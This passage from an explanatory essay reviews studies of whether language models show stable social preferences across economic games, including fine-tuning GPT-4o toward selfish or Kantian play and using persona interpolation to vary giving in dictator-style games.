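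Time also affects models differently. A model that plays the game in a fresh conversation has no memory of earlier sessions, so it can't learn from them that nobody reacts to a selfish choice, as the students in Magdeburg may have. Its weights don't change between March and June either. The closest equivalent to the passing of months is the release of a new version, which a company may offer under the same product name.

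### Stable preferences in the weights

Some researchers have looked for stable values in models without using the dictator game. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred. They assumed that each outcome x has a utility that varies randomly around a mean μₓ with variance σₓ², so that the model prefers x to y with probability

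Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are equal, the probability is one half. Larger models fit this description better and had fewer circular preferences. The fitted utilities also changed little when Mazeika and colleagues reworded the questions or relabelled the options.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion about how consistent models' expressed values are in surveys and similar tasks. The answers changed with the format of the question, and a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others. A case study showed that a model can seem to value some lives more than others when it must pick one of two options, and that this can change when it may also answer that it has no preference.

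The two results conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues kept the forced choice between two options and varied the wording, while Khan and colleagues varied the choice itself. A stable ranking under forced choice may not predict much about what a model does when it has more options, just as people's gifts change when they may also take. Both studies also concern stated preferences, which can be a poor guide to how a model divides the money when it plays. The ranking in *Utility Engineering* is one model's ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the more generous of two models stays the more generous across situations.

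### Training a preference into a model

If generosity can be a property of a model's weights, training the model on one task should change its behaviour in others. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on a small set of 400 examples. Each example contained a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, a worked calculation and the best answer.

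One version of the model learned from answers that maximised its own payoff. The other learned from answers that gave equal weight to the model's own payoff and to a Kantian question, what it would earn if the other player acted as it did:

u = (1 − κ) · (payoff given what the other is expected to do) + κ · (payoff if the other does the same), with κ = 0.5

They then tested both versions in six prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games, with 50 runs of each. The payoffs were the same as in an earlier experiment with 112 people.

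| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Trained on self-interest | Trained on the Kantian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after the other player has cooperated (prisoner's dilemma) | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money to someone who invested (trust game) | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts an unequal offer (ultimatum game) | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The training clearly had effects outside the game it used, but the results don't fit a preference that the model carried from game to game. The choice in the first two rows is almost the same, between an equal payoff for both players and a higher one for oneself at the other's expense. The model trained on self-interest always took the higher payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, but returned the money in more than half of the trust games.

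In the ultimatum game, the selfish model erred in the opposite direction. A selfish player should accept every offer, because rejecting one left a player with 10 points and even the worst offer was 15. The model rejected the worst offer in all 50 runs. The Kantian model accepted it in only 2 percent of runs, although Lu and colleagues write that a Kantian player accepts any offer. The training seems to have taught each model a way of playing that partly transferred, along with habits that fit neither utility function.

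Lu and colleagues also fitted one utility function to all of each model's choices. For the original GPT-4o, the loss from being ahead (β) was 0.61 and the loss from being behind (α) was 0.04. For people, β was 0.24 and α was 0.16. Training on self-interest lowered β to 0.22 when the target was zero, and training on the Kantian rule raised κ from 0.05 to 0.41 when the target was 0.5. They caution that these numbers summarise behaviour and shouldn't be read as the model's real preferences.

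Their pricing experiment tests stability across prompts more directly. Two sellers repeatedly set prices, and the prompt encouraged them either to collude or to compete. The original GPT-4o changed its prices most between the two prompts, the version trained on self-interest changed them less, and the Kantian version changed them least. Fine-tuning may therefore make a model less dependent on its instructions. When the system prompt described the original model as self-interested or moral, without fine-tuning, the model cooperated at high rates in both cases and didn't respond to payoffs as either description implied.

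None of the three test games was a dictator game. The choice closest to giving was returning money in the trust game, but the other player had taken a risk first, so a model may have been rewarding that trust. Adding List's four groups to the test would show whether a model trained to be fair in one game still gives when it is also allowed to take money.

### Ranking personas

Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, treated the persona as the agent and varied how strongly a model adopted it. They wrote descriptions of people who were very high or very low in honesty-humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. At each step of its reply, the model scored the possible next words under both descriptions, and the two sets of scores were combined as

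softmax(P_A + λ(P_A − P_B))

where A is the high description, B is the low one, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Raising λ moves the reply towards the high description and lowering it moves the reply towards the low one. They used seven values of λ from −30 to 30 and asked the model how much of $100 it would give a coworker.

The correlation between λ and the gift was 0.74 for honesty-humility, 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality. The three traits rank in the same order in studies of people, where honesty-humility best predicts giving. The pattern is real, but some of it was built in, because the description of high honesty-humility told the model that it never takes advantage of others.

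The correlation shows only that stronger honesty-humility goes with larger gifts in one version of the game. For the ranking to be stable, the persona at λ = 20 would also have to give more than the persona at λ = −20 when the game has a taking option or different wording.

Yeh and colleagues came close to collecting the data for this. In another experiment, they ran personas of varying strength through the dictator game, the game of chicken, and a "thieves game" in which the model decides how much to steal from the other player. The thieves game is a dictator game framed as taking, with a loaded verb. They then trained a small network to estimate λ from the model's replies. For honesty-humility, where λ ran from −10 to 2, the network's average squared error was 2.96. If the values were evenly spread, always guessing the middle of that range would give an error of about 13.

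The network could recognise the strength of a persona from the replies in the three games combined. But it used the model's words as well as its choices, and may have recognised an honest character by the way it explained itself. Comparing how much each persona gave in the dictator game with how much it stole in the thieves game would show whether the personas rank the same way in both, and would require no new runs of the model.
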